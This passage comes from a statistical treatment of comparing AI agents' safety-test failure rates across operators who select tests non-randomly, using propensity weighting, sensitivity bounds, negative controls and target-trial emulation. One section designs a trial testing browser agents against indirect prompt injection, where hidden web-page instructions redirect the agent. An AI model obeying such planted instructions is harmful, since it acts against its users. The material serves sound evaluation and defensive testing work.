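### Weighting the results of A and B

In the example of agents A and B, difficulty is the only feature. A took 200 of the 1,100 easy tests and 800 of the 900 hard ones, so its propensity scores are 18% and 89%. Inverse weighting divides each result by the chance that the agent in question would take that kind of test:

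| | Chance | Weight | Runs | Weighted runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 200/1,100 | 5.5 | 200 | 1,100 | 4 | 22 |
| A, hard | 800/900 | 1.125 | 800 | 900 | 160 | 180 |
| B, easy | 900/1,100 | 1.22 | 900 | 1,100 | 36 | 44 |
| B, hard | 100/900 | 9 | 100 | 900 | 30 | 270 |

After weighting, each agent has 1,100 easy runs and 900 hard ones. A's failure rate is 202/2,000, or 10.1%, and B's is 314/2,000, or 15.7%.

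These figures match those from reweighting to the pooled mix, because the two methods use the same arithmetic when there is only one feature. Inverse weighting is useful when there are too many features to tabulate. It uses the pooled mix by default. To use A's mix instead, an analyst leaves A's results unchanged and weights each of B's results by the odds $e/(1-e)$, which are 0.22 for easy tests and 8 for hard ones. B's rate is then 24.8%, as before.

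### Running out of overlap

Each of B's 100 hard tests counts nine times. If B's operator had run fewer of them, each would have to count for more. The next table keeps B's total at 1,000 tests and its failure rates at 4% and 30%.

| B's hard tests | Weight of each | A's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5.6 (1.2 to 10.0) |
| 50 | 17 | 5.4 (−0.3 to 11.1) |
| 20 | 41 | 5.3 (−3.1 to 13.7) |
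| 10 | 81 | 5.2 (−6.4 to 16.9) |

Even with 100 hard tests, the corrected lead is only just distinguishable from zero, and with 50 it isn't. If B took a single hard test, that test would have a weight of 801, and B's estimated failure rate would be 2.4% if it passed and 42.4% if it failed. If B took no hard tests, there would be no hard-test results to reweight, but the analyst could drop the hard tests and report that A fails 2% of easy tests and B fails 4%, which is a correct but narrower comparison.

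Analysts often cap extreme weights. Tsiourvas and colleagues, for instance, clip theirs at the 5th and 95th percentiles. A cap makes the estimate steadier but lets some of the confounding back in. If we cap the weights at 4 in the first of these tables, A's failure rate becomes 11.5% and B's becomes 10.9%, so B, the less safe agent, again appears safer.

### The doubly robust estimator

A different way to fill in the missing results is to predict them. An analyst could fit a model $\hat r_B(x)$ of how often B fails tests with features $x$, and average its predictions over all $N$ tests. The doubly robust estimator starts from that average and uses inverse weighting to correct its errors:

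$$\hat\mu_B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat r_B(x_i)+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{B\text{ took test }i\}}{\hat p_B(x_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat r_B(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the agent failed test $i$, and $\hat p_B(x)$ is the estimated chance that a test goes to B.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that B fails 4% of easy tests but wrongly predicts 20% for hard ones. Its predictions average 11.2% over the 2,000 tests. B actually failed 30 of the 100 hard tests it took, 10 more than predicted. Each of these extra failures has a weight of 9, so together they add 90/2,000, or 4.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 15.7%. Now suppose the predictions are right and the weights are wrong. The errors $Y_i-\hat r_B(x_i)$ sum to zero within each kind of test, so the wrong weights have no effect and the estimate is still 15.7%.

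So only one of the two models has to be right. If both are wrong, the estimate generally is too. For example, with the 20% prediction and a weight of 4 instead of 9, it would be 13.2%.

But both chances depend on the same recorded features. If nobody recorded which tests were hard, the estimated chance of a test going to A is 50% for every test, and the best available predictions are the raw failure rates. Both models fit the records perfectly, but the doubly robust estimates are 16.4% for A and 6.6% for B, the same misleading figures we started with. Double robustness also doesn't fix a lack of overlap. If B took no hard tests, its estimate for hard tests is extrapolated entirely from easy ones. And if the two operators count failures differently, a correct model of each operator's counts will reproduce the difference.

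### Thousands of runs, two decisions

The standard formulas assume that each run was assigned at random, with odds that depend on the test. But A's operator drew up one test plan and B's operator drew up another, so the 2,000 runs may contain only two independent assignment decisions. The fraction 200/1,100 is the share of easy tests that went to A, about 18%, and not a probability that anyone used to assign them.

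Any other difference between the operators could therefore also explain a difference between the agents' results. Education researchers face the same problem in trials where one school uses a new textbook and another keeps the old one. Testing a thousand pupils at each school measures the gap between the schools very precisely but doesn't show whether the textbook caused it.

Suppose operators have unrecorded habits, such as how patiently their staff probe for weaknesses, that shift failure rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. These habits add a standard deviation of 4.2 points to the gap between two operators, which gives a 95% margin of about 8.3 points however many tests they run. A's corrected lead of 5.6 points is within that margin. If ten unconnected organisations tested each agent, this margin would fall to 2.6 points, but few agents are tested by that many.

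Many operators also assign tests by fixed rules. In tiered testing, for example, the chance of being given a hard test is one for an agent above the capability threshold and zero for an agent below it. Agents above and below the threshold therefore have no overlap on hard tests, even if the operators disclose everything, including the rule.

Adding more features to the propensity model can make the reweighting worse. If A's operator stores its tests in one file format and B's uses another, a model that includes the format will predict the assignment perfectly, and every propensity score will be zero or one. The format has nothing to do with failure, so the analyst should leave it out. But two operators may differ in dozens of such ways, and it won't always be obvious which differences are related to failure.

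### Learning from routers

The method is better suited to usage data, in which a person or program chooses a model separately for each request. For example, a program called a router sends each prompt to one of several language models, balancing accuracy against cost. Its log records only how the chosen model did on each prompt, so a new router trained on that log learns from data that depends on the old router's choices.

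Tsiourvas and colleagues tested a correction on SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. They kept one model's answer per prompt to create an artificial log, and hid the rest so they could check the results. With cost ignored, a router trained on the complete data scored 86.0 for accuracy, and one trained on the log without correction scored 66.9. A third, trained by ordinary regression on doubly robust estimates, scored 83.5. The researchers' best new methods use the same estimates but train the router directly to minimise its losses, and they scored 85.0.

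A router that predicted each model's performance with a separate regression, without weights, scored 83.3, so most of that recovery didn't require propensity scores.

The artificial log also had more overlap between models than an operator's log would, which makes reweighting easier. The researchers drew one model per prompt with probability proportional to $e^{a}$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on that prompt. If answers are either right or wrong, a model that would get the prompt right is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one that would get it wrong, and every model has at least about a 3% chance.

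Ignorability is more doubtful, because the draw depends on the outcome. A model that answers half of all prompts correctly would be right in a little over 70% of its log entries. The recorded features (a numerical summary of the prompt's text) can remove that inflation only to the extent that they predict which prompts each model gets right. A router can still do well, since all 13 models get a similar boost and the best one usually still ranks first. But when an operator picks tests its own agent will pass, its rivals don't get a similar boost.

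### Confounded logs, a small experiment and replay

When people choose the model themselves, their reasons may not be recorded. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and then give it high marks. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to compare models in this situation with two further sources of data: a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and replay, which means running any of the models again on stored prompts.

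Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the user's score. Their theorem gives the average score that model $a$ would get on prompt $x$ if everyone had to use it:

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^\star(x,M)\big],\qquad r^\star(x,m)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,M=m,\text{experiment}]$$

To apply this method, an analyst runs the model on a prompt to see what it produces, uses the experiment to estimate how users score such outputs, and averages the estimated scores. Random assignment matters in the second step because it keeps the scores for brief summaries from coming mainly from people who went looking for them. Averaging these results over prompts gives the model's overall value.

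The formula doesn't use the log. The log can make the estimates less noisy, but the comparison isn't valid without the experiment, however many entries the log has. A valid comparison also requires, among other conditions, that replay reproduce what the model does in live use and that the experiment include outputs like the replayed ones.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the data, using summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. The summaries were real and were scored by a language model, but the researchers created the confounded logs and the experiments by resampling. They measured regret, which is how much lower the recommended model scored than the best one. The most successful method pooled the log and the experiment, with a weight tuned on the experimental data. The confounded log alone came second on average across 48 settings, narrowly ahead of the experiment alone.

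A biased log can do better than an unbiased experiment if the experiment is small enough. With 20 randomised scores, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.014 to 0.017, compared with 0.012 to 0.013 for the log. With 200 scores, its regret fell to about 0.012, the same as for a log of 20,000 entries. How well the log does depends on the strength of the confounding, which the researchers chose here but which is unknown in a real log.

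The doubly robust correction did badly in this setting. Jin and Syrgkanis report its effect on the models' estimated values for four of the methods. The typical error fell from 0.048 to 0.039 for the method that used only the log, but rose for the other three. It almost doubled, from 0.084 to 0.161, for the method that used only the experiment. With up to 20 models to choose from, a hundred randomised scores give only a handful per model, so each score gets a large weight.

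The theorem is hard to apply to agents mainly because it covers only single-round generation, in which a model gives one answer to a stored prompt. It allows a user's unrecorded traits to affect the choice of model and the score, but not the output. A coding agent violates this condition when it asks the developer a question, because a skilled developer gives a better answer and the agent's later actions then depend on a skill that the log doesn't record. Replay is also harder with agents, because if the replayed agent emails someone the original agent didn't, the log contains no reply and somebody has to make one up.

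Staged safety tests are easier in one respect, because they often have no live user. If a fixed rule also decides from the transcript whether the agent failed, no one's preferences affect the run or the score. An evaluator who can run both agents on the same tests then doesn't need the randomised experiment or the log.

### Crash rates of automated cars

Automated cars can't repeat the same journey, so researchers who compare them with human drivers have to adjust for where and when each group drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, chooses the districts it serves, and its riders choose when to travel, and both choices affect the risk. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are roughly two to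 six times the average. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo drives. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated

$$\text{benchmark}=\sum_s \frac{c_s}{M_H}\cdot\frac{f^W_s}{f^H_s}$$

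where $c_s$ is the number of human crashes in cell $s$, $M_H$ is the total human mileage, and $f^W_s$ and $f^H_s$ are the shares of Waymo's and of human mileage in that cell. The last ratio is, up to a constant, the odds that a mile driven in the cell was Waymo's. This is the same weighting that put B's results on A's mix of tests. Overlap was nearly complete, since only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles fell in cells without human mileage data.

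In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was below 1 during Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles there, most of which were in and around the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than average. An unadjusted comparison would at first have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers, then understated it as the company moved into the busier north-east of the city.

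The Phoenix figures are closer to a comparison between two agents. Waymo's older Chrysler minivans drove only in the suburb of Chandler, where the factor was 1.01. Its newer Jaguars covered a much wider area, including downtown, with a factor of 1.14. Comparing the two fleets' raw crash rates would have overstated the Jaguars' risk relative to the minivans by about 13% because of the streets they drove on.

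Chen and colleagues had to adjust for location and time of day separately, and had hourly data only for San Francisco in 2016. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, the newest version, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts for location, time of day and day of the week together. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Human drivers with Waymo's pattern of driving would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers adjusted to that pattern, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. If the factor for injury crashes lies in the same range, the unadjusted reduction would have been about 69% to 75%, so Waymo's cars come out safer than human drivers with or without the adjustment.

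Waymo's researchers carried out both studies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provide a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. They did not adjust for time of day, which probably made Waymo look worse.

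Chen and colleagues list weather, season and any differences in risk within a cell as factors left unadjusted, and Scanlon and colleagues' newer study does not explicitly address any of them. Waymo's cars stop operating in very heavy rain or fog, but the human benchmark includes crashes in such weather, so it is slightly too high. Chen and colleagues say such conditions are rare in these cities.

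Other gaps concern which crashes are counted and whether anyone was in the car. About 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo's public dashboard, *Safety Impact*, corrects its figures for all injuries to account for this, but not those for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no suitable estimate. Leaving out the correction probably makes Waymo look worse. Empty cars have the opposite effect. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Correcting for that would require separate mileage figures for occupied and empty cars, which nobody publishes.

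All these studies compare one company's cars with people. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that comparing two companies' cars would require the same adjustment for both. But American regulators require companies to report crashes and not mileage, and only Waymo has released enough data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that each group has. This covers every company that files crash reports, but it can't show which company's cars crash more often. Safety tests also need a denominator, which for an agent is the full list of tests it took, including those it passed, with the features of each test.

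## How much hidden selection would overturn a result

A complete list of the tests an agent took may not record why its operator chose them. An analyst can't adjust for an unrecorded reason, but can calculate how strong its influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Economists and epidemiologists developed the methods for this, and applying them to safety tests again relies on analogy.

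### Worst-case bounds

Suppose B's operator had run no hard tests, and a buyer wants to compare failure rates on a mix of half easy and half hard tests. If A's results are typical of each kind of test, its rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. B fails 4% of easy tests but might fail anywhere from 0% to 100% of hard ones, so its rate on the mix is between 2% and 52%. B is safer than A only if it would fail fewer than 18% of hard tests.

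Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues for reporting ranges like this one instead of a single best guess. If an analyst has results for a share $r$ of the tests, and the agent failed a share $f$ of those, its failure rate $F$ on all the tests satisfies

$$fr \;\le\; F \;\le\; fr + (1-r)$$

The range of possible failure rates is exactly as wide as the share of tests with missing results. For the operator that ran 60 of 100 tests and reported six failures, the agent's failure rate on all 100 is between 6% and 46%. The range would be the same if the operator had run 6,000 of 10,000 tests and reported 600 failures.

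The range for a difference between two agents is wider still. In the original example, each of the 2,000 runs went to only one agent. Without the difficulty labels, A's failure rate on all 2,000 could be anything from 8.2% to 58.2%, and B's anything from 3.3% to 53.3%. A's rate could therefore be anywhere from 45 points lower than B's to 55 points higher. Whenever each run goes to only one agent, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so worst-case bounds can't show which agent is safer without a further assumption.

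Results like this have discouraged people from using worst-case analysis. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954, then decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski responds that a wide range correctly describes what the data can establish. He argues that any narrower answer depends on assumptions, and that stronger assumptions make it less credible.

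Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. For B, that might look like this:

| Assumption about B | B's failure rate on hard tests | B's failure rate on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 2–52% |
| Hard tests are no easier than easy ones | 4–100% | 4–52% |
| Hard tests multiply the odds of failing by 6 to 24.5 | 20–51% | 12–27% |
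| Hard tests multiply the odds of failing by 12.25, as they do for A | 34% | 19% |

The second row uses a monotonicity assumption, which narrows the range even though B took no hard tests. A's 11% is still inside that range, so the assumption doesn't settle which agent is safer. It could also be false if B's operator had trained it on the tests that other agents find hard. The third row assumes that hard tests multiply B's odds of failing by between about half and twice as much as they multiply A's, which is enough to conclude that A is safer. That conclusion holds whenever the multiplier for B is above 5.3, so two people who disagree about its exact value may still agree about which agent is safer.

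Combining data from several sources can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, three doctors' records put the survival rate under a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the treatment works equally well for all three groups of patients, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Both limits come from the two wider ranges. Three laboratories that each published part of their results on the same agent could combine them in the same way, provided that their full sets of tests were equally hard. If the ranges didn't overlap, the tests couldn't have been equally hard.

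A buyer may have to choose an agent before anyone runs the missing tests. Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. With no assumptions about B, choosing A could mean a failure rate up to 9 points higher than necessary (11% instead of 2%), while choosing B could mean one up to 41 points higher (52% instead of 11%). The rule therefore favours A, although this isn't evidence that A is safer.

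### Bias factors and E-values

Worst-case bounds allow the operators' choices to have any effect at all. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, instead ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. They measure its strength with two ratios. For two agents, let $G$ be the largest ratio, over all kinds of test, between a kind's share of A's tests and its share of B's. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between one agent's failure rates on two kinds of test. Confounding can then inflate the ratio of A's failure rate to B's by at most the bias factor

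$$BF=\frac{G\,D}{G+D-1}$$

In the original example, A fails 16.4% of its tests and B fails 6.6%, a raw ratio of 2.48. Hard tests make up 80% of A's mix and 10% of B's, so $G$ = 8. A fails hard tests ten times as often as easy ones, and B 7.5 times as often, so $D$ = 10. The bias factor is 80/17, or 4.7, which is more than enough to explain the raw ratio away. Dividing 2.48 by 4.7 gives 0.53, so A's failure rate might be only about half of B's on equal terms. (On the pooled mix it is actually 0.64 times B's.)

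When nobody knows the two ratios, researchers often report the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest value that the larger of the two ratios could have if confounding explains the whole result. Setting $G$ and $D$ both equal to $E$ and the bias factor equal to the raw ratio $RR$ gives $E^2 = RR\,(2E-1)$, and solving for $E$ gives

$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

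The E-value for a raw ratio of 2.48 is about 4.4. If neither ratio reached 4.4, confounding could not explain all of A's higher failure rate.

The method grew out of the argument over smoking. Hammond and Horn found that smokers got lung cancer 10.73 times as often as non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both. Ding and VanderWeele show that even if the gene were 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73, smokers would still have at least 1.9 times the risk of non-smokers after accounting for the gene. To explain the whole association, both ratios would have to be about 21.

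Ratios that would be extremely unusual for a gene are common in safety tests, because people write hard tests to produce failures and operators choose them on purpose. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, two scorers' unsafe rates for the same responses differed by a factor of 8. If A's operator always used the strict scorer and B's always used the lenient one, $G$ would be infinite and the bias factor would be 8. An E-value of 4.4 therefore does little to rule out hidden selection in a comparison between operators.

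### Objections to the E-value

John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected in 2019 that the E-value is a fixed function of the risk ratio and therefore adds no information beyond the risk ratio itself. They also pointed out that there can be no general rule for how large an E-value has to be, so a researcher can report one and call the result robust without naming any plausible confounder.

Defenders reply that readers can't easily do the conversion in their heads, and that the E-value is meant to be compared with the strength of confounders known in the field. Ding and VanderWeele don't rely on the single number in the original paper either. They say the most informative way to report the analysis is a table of many combinations of the two ratios, including extreme ones. At the very least, they want researchers to report how much confounding would move the estimate to no effect, and how much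 would do the same for the nearer end of its confidence interval.

The E-value for the confidence limit nearer to 1 can be much less reassuring than the E-value for the estimate. After reweighting to the pooled mix, B fails 1.55 times as often as A, which gives an E-value of 2.5. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio starts at about 1.14, which gives an E-value of only 1.5, and differences in the operators' unrecorded habits could be that strong.

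An E-value can also overstate the danger from hidden selection. Two ratios of 4.4 produce a bias of 2.48 only in the worst case, where all of A's tests and 23% of B's are hard. If 44% of A's tests and 10% of B's were hard, the ratios would be the same but the bias would be 1.86. But the two ratios describe all the hidden differences together, so an analyst can't rule out their combined effect by dismissing each one separately. The calculation also covers only confounding, not selective disclosure.

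As Ding and VanderWeele explain, "without assumptions" in the paper's title refers to calculating how strong confounding must be to explain a result. Claiming that the actual confounding is weaker than that does require an assumption about the confounder. Analysts who assume nothing about the strength of confounding are left with worst-case bounds. Peña (2021), in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, gives a version of these bounds for ratios, due to Arvid Sjölander. In the original example, the bounds put A's true failure rate between 0.15 and 17.6 times B's.

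*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes a simpler sensitivity analysis, based directly on the potential outcomes, that may suit agents better. The analyst would estimate how many times as often B would fail on A's tests as on its own tests. If this number is above 2.48, A is safer than B on A's tests. In the example, the true number is 3.8. An experienced tester who looked through both sets of tests could probably make a reasonable guess at this number, but guessing two maximum ratios is harder.

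### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which no difference should appear. For example, teachers can't plausibly make pupils taller, so if a method finds that some do, it is probably picking up differences between the pupils. In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, a paper on medical evidence, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) say that such checks make otherwise untestable assumptions about confounding partly falsifiable. It can be hard to agree on what a failed check means, as a long dispute over how to grade schoolteachers shows.

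Many American school districts have graded teachers with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher raises pupils' test results after adjusting for earlier results and sometimes for family background. Schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. Parents ask for particular teachers, and some teachers have a reputation for handling difficult children. The teachers here correspond to the AI agents, and the pupils to the safety tests.

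In 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein tested three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, but the models estimated large effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. The obvious explanation was that schools sort pupils by something related to their progress.

Goldhaber and Chaplin, in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, replied that the check can produce large future-teacher effects even when schools assign pupils at random. They also argued that sorting doesn't have to cause bias. If a school gives one fifth-grade teacher the pupils with the best fourth-grade scores, that teacher will appear to have affected those scores. But a model that compares pupils with the same fourth-grade scores already accounts for this sorting.

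*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) took a different approach, using records on more than a million children in New York City. When a teacher with a high score leaves a school, the next year's pupils in that grade should do worse by the amount the score predicts. On average, results changed by 0.96 points for every point predicted, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger) reached the same conclusion with the same method.

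Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got a similar figure, 1.03. As another negative control, he checked pupils' scores from the year before, which the arrival of a better teacher shouldn't change. Those scores rose by 0.14 points for every point of predicted improvement. After he adjusted for such changes in the pupils, the main figure was never above 0.93, and he preferred an estimate of about 0.85.

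In a reply, also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) objected that this control was invalid because teachers' scores are calculated from past test results. If a class has a lucky year with a teacher who then follows it into the next grade, the luck raises both the teacher's score and the pupils' earlier results. When they left out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the corresponding figure for New York fell from 0.17 to 0.05, which is no longer statistically significant, while the main result hardly changed. Rothstein answered that the problem also appeared when he predicted pupils' results only from characteristics such as race and eligibility for free school lunches, which don't involve past scores. Chetty and colleagues had found no such pattern with parents' income in New York.

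They never agreed, although the remaining gap was fairly small. As Chetty and colleagues pointed out, even the lowest of the estimates they discussed implied that 86% of the differences in teachers' scores reflected real effects on pupils. But that is an average over many teachers, and individual scores can be wrong even when the average forecast is perfect. If $\mu$ is a teacher's true effect and $b$ is the lasting bias in the teacher's score, the slope that both sides were estimating is

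$$\lambda=\frac{V(\mu)+\mathrm{cov}(\mu,b)}{V(\mu)+V(b)+2\,\mathrm{cov}(\mu,b)}$$

Suppose that good teachers tend to get pupils who make them look worse, so that the true effect $\mu$ and the bias $b$ have a correlation of −0.3, and that the standard deviation of $b$ is 30% of that of $\mu$. Then $\lambda$ is exactly 1, even though many individual scores are inaccurate. A school district that wants to raise average results can accept these errors. A buyer choosing between two agents is in a position more like that of a teacher facing dismissal, to whom the error in a single score matters.

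Random assignment avoids much of this argument. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (2013), Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues rated teachers in six districts in 2009–10, using their pupils' gains, videos of lessons and pupil surveys. The next year, they randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same grade and subject within each school. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, each point of predicted effectiveness corresponded to a gain of 0.96 points on state tests and 0.66 on more demanding ones. So the ratings were about right on average for the state tests, even though they were based on classes that had not been randomly assigned.

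Many pupils didn't stay with their assigned teachers, and only about 30% of the assigned difference in teacher effectiveness reached them. Kane and colleagues corrected for this statistically and found no sign that it had spoiled the experiment. Rothstein disagreed, and *A Review of the Latest Gates MET Study* (Ravitch, 2013) reproduces the summary of his review, which describes the experimental protocol as compromised. The experiment also couldn't check comparisons between schools, since nobody moved pupils or teachers from one school to another. That check would have been the most useful one here, because comparing agents tested by different operators is closer to comparing teachers at different schools.

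### One agent, two operators

In an AI counterpart, two operators would test the same agent, C, with its model version, harness and settings fixed. Each operator would choose tests for C the way it does for its own agent. Any difference between C's two failure rates, beyond chance, would then come from the operators.

Suppose C fails 3% of easy tests and 12% of hard ones. On A's mix it would fail 10.2% of the time, and on B's mix 3.9%. A buyer who saw this gap of 6.3 points would have reason not to compare A's and B's published rates. The buyer couldn't tell from the gap whether the cause was harder tests, more attempts or a stricter rule for counting failures, or which operator's approach was better.

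The buyer also couldn't correct the comparison by subtracting C's gap of 6.3 points from the raw gap of 9.8. That would still leave A looking 3.5 points worse, because C is less sensitive to difficulty than B. If B were used in place of C, the gap would be 18.2 points, which is exactly the bias in the raw comparison when A's mix is the standard. But if A's operator can test B, the buyer can compare both agents on A's tests and doesn't need a negative control. C is useful when rivals won't share their agents, since it could be an older agent that anyone can run.

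The check is most informative after a correction. If reweighting has removed the difference in difficulty, C's two failure rates should be about equal. If they were still 7% and 12%, something unrecorded would be inflating one operator's failure rates by a factor of about 1.7. That is larger than the corrected ratio of 1.55 between B and A, so A's lead wouldn't be secure. This factor gives analysts something to compare an E-value with, which critics say is usually missing. Analysts would have to keep C's results out of the correction, though. Using those results to estimate how hard each operator's tests were would tend to make C's two rates match automatically, a circularity like the one Chetty and colleagues complained of.

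Finding no gap would be weaker evidence than it looks. With 200 runs at each operator and a failure rate of around 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, slightly more than A's lead. With 2,000 runs each, it would be about 2 points. Even a precisely measured gap of zero would not rule out selection that favours a particular agent. If each operator drops half of the tests its own agent fails, and C's weaknesses are unrelated to those of A and B, C will fail equally often under both operators while A and B both look safer than they are.

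## Specifying the trial that the comparison should imitate

Analysts may be unable to remove hidden selection from two operators' results, but they can at least avoid adding errors of their own. Epidemiologists try to do this with target-trial emulation. They first describe the randomised trial that would answer their question (the target trial), then imitate each part of it as closely as they can using records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Applying this method to safety tests is again an argument by analogy.

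Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, explain the method with a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer. Its protocol has seven parts:

- Eligibility: women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years.
- Treatment strategies: start oestrogen plus progestin now and stay on it unless a serious illness such as a heart attack occurs, or take no hormones.
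- Assignment: at random, with the women knowing which strategy they have.
- Follow-up: from randomisation until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or the end of five years.
- Outcome: breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist.
- Causal contrast: the effect of being assigned to a strategy (the intention-to-treat effect) and the effect of actually following it (the per-protocol effect).
- Analysis: a comparison of five-year risks, with adjustments for women who leave the study or change strategy.

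With insurance records, researchers would find women who met the criteria, separate those who started the therapy at that point from those who didn't, and adjust for differences between the groups. They might have to change the question to fit the records. For example, if a trial would exclude women with certain mammogram findings, but the records show only that a mammogram took place, the researchers have to decide whether a trial that included those women would still be useful.

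### A protocol for two browser agents

Suppose a company is choosing between two browser agents, J and K, which carry out tasks on websites. It worries about indirect prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions on a web page tell the agent to do something the user never asked for. The table gives a possible trial protocol. The last column lists what the company might not learn from two separate operator reports that each gave a failure rate and a short description of the tests.

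| Part | Trial protocol | What the two reports might leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 200 tasks drawn at random from the company's ordinary web use, each paired with 10 hidden instructions | Where the tasks came from, which ones the operator dropped, and whether the agent had trained on them |
| Strategies | J and K as sold on 1 June, each with its own harness and default settings | The exact model and harness versions, and whether the agent had to ask before risky actions |
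| Assignment | A random half of the 2,000 pairs goes to each agent | Why the operator chose these tests, and what it already knew about its agent's weaknesses |
| Time zero | The moment the agent, frozen since 1 June, receives the task in a clean browser | The dates of the runs and of any patches |
| Follow-up | Until the agent finishes, refuses, crashes or has taken 50 actions, with one attempt per pair | The length of the runs, and how many attempts the attackers had |
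| Outcome | The browser log shows that the agent did any part of what the hidden instruction asked | The rule for partial obedience, and who or what scored the runs |
| Causal contrast | The difference in failure rates over all assigned runs, including refusals and crashes | Whether refusals and crashes are in the total |
| Analysis | A margin of error that allows for repeated tasks, and new runs only where the test equipment broke down | Results for each task, and the number of discarded runs |

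Time zero has its own row because Hernán and Robins treat it separately from the seven parts. In the protocol, each agent keeps its own harness because the company would buy the two together, although evaluators disagree about whether to use a common harness.

The rule for counting refusals and crashes can determine which agent looks safer. Suppose J obeys the hidden instruction in 8% of runs and refuses or crashes in another 2%, while K obeys it in 6% and refuses or crashes in 40%. K has the lower failure rate over all runs. If the operators exclude refusals and crashes, K's rate rises to 10% and J's only to 8.2%, so J looks safer.

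Counting every assigned run corresponds to an intention-to-treat analysis. It shows how often the company would suffer a failure if it gave its tasks to each agent, but it favours an agent that gets lost before reaching the dangerous page. Evaluators should therefore report unfinished runs alongside the failure rate.

Leaving out refused runs may make the remaining runs no longer comparable, so the result may not be the per-protocol effect. If K refuses mainly when a page looks suspicious, the runs it finishes will contain subtler attacks than J's. Hernán and Robins warn against this kind of selection, in which researchers decide who is eligible based on something that happened after the start.

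Scoring can also favour one agent. Doctors who know that a woman takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer, and so find more of it even if the hormones are harmless. Medical researchers usually can't undo this with existing records. But if both operators keep full transcripts, an evaluator can remove the agents' names and rescore all the runs by the same rule.

If the reports don't identify the versions, the analyst can't fill in the second row. The comparison is then between whatever J's and K's operators were running that spring, and neither an experimenter nor a buyer could choose between those.

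### Immortal time and surviving versions

Some errors occur even without confounding. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) traces them to three events not all happening at the same moment: the patient becomes eligible, the patient is assigned to a treatment, and researchers start counting outcomes.

Their main example is aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. Suppose researchers start counting deaths a month after surgery, but put patients in the aspirin group only if they later fill three prescriptions, which takes at least a year. Nobody in that group can die in the first year, because anyone who did would not have filled the third prescription. Epidemiologists call that year immortal time. Even if aspirin does nothing, it will appear to save lives. If a tenth of the surviving patients die each year,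 41% of all patients will die within five years, but only 34% of those who fill a third prescription at the end of the first year.

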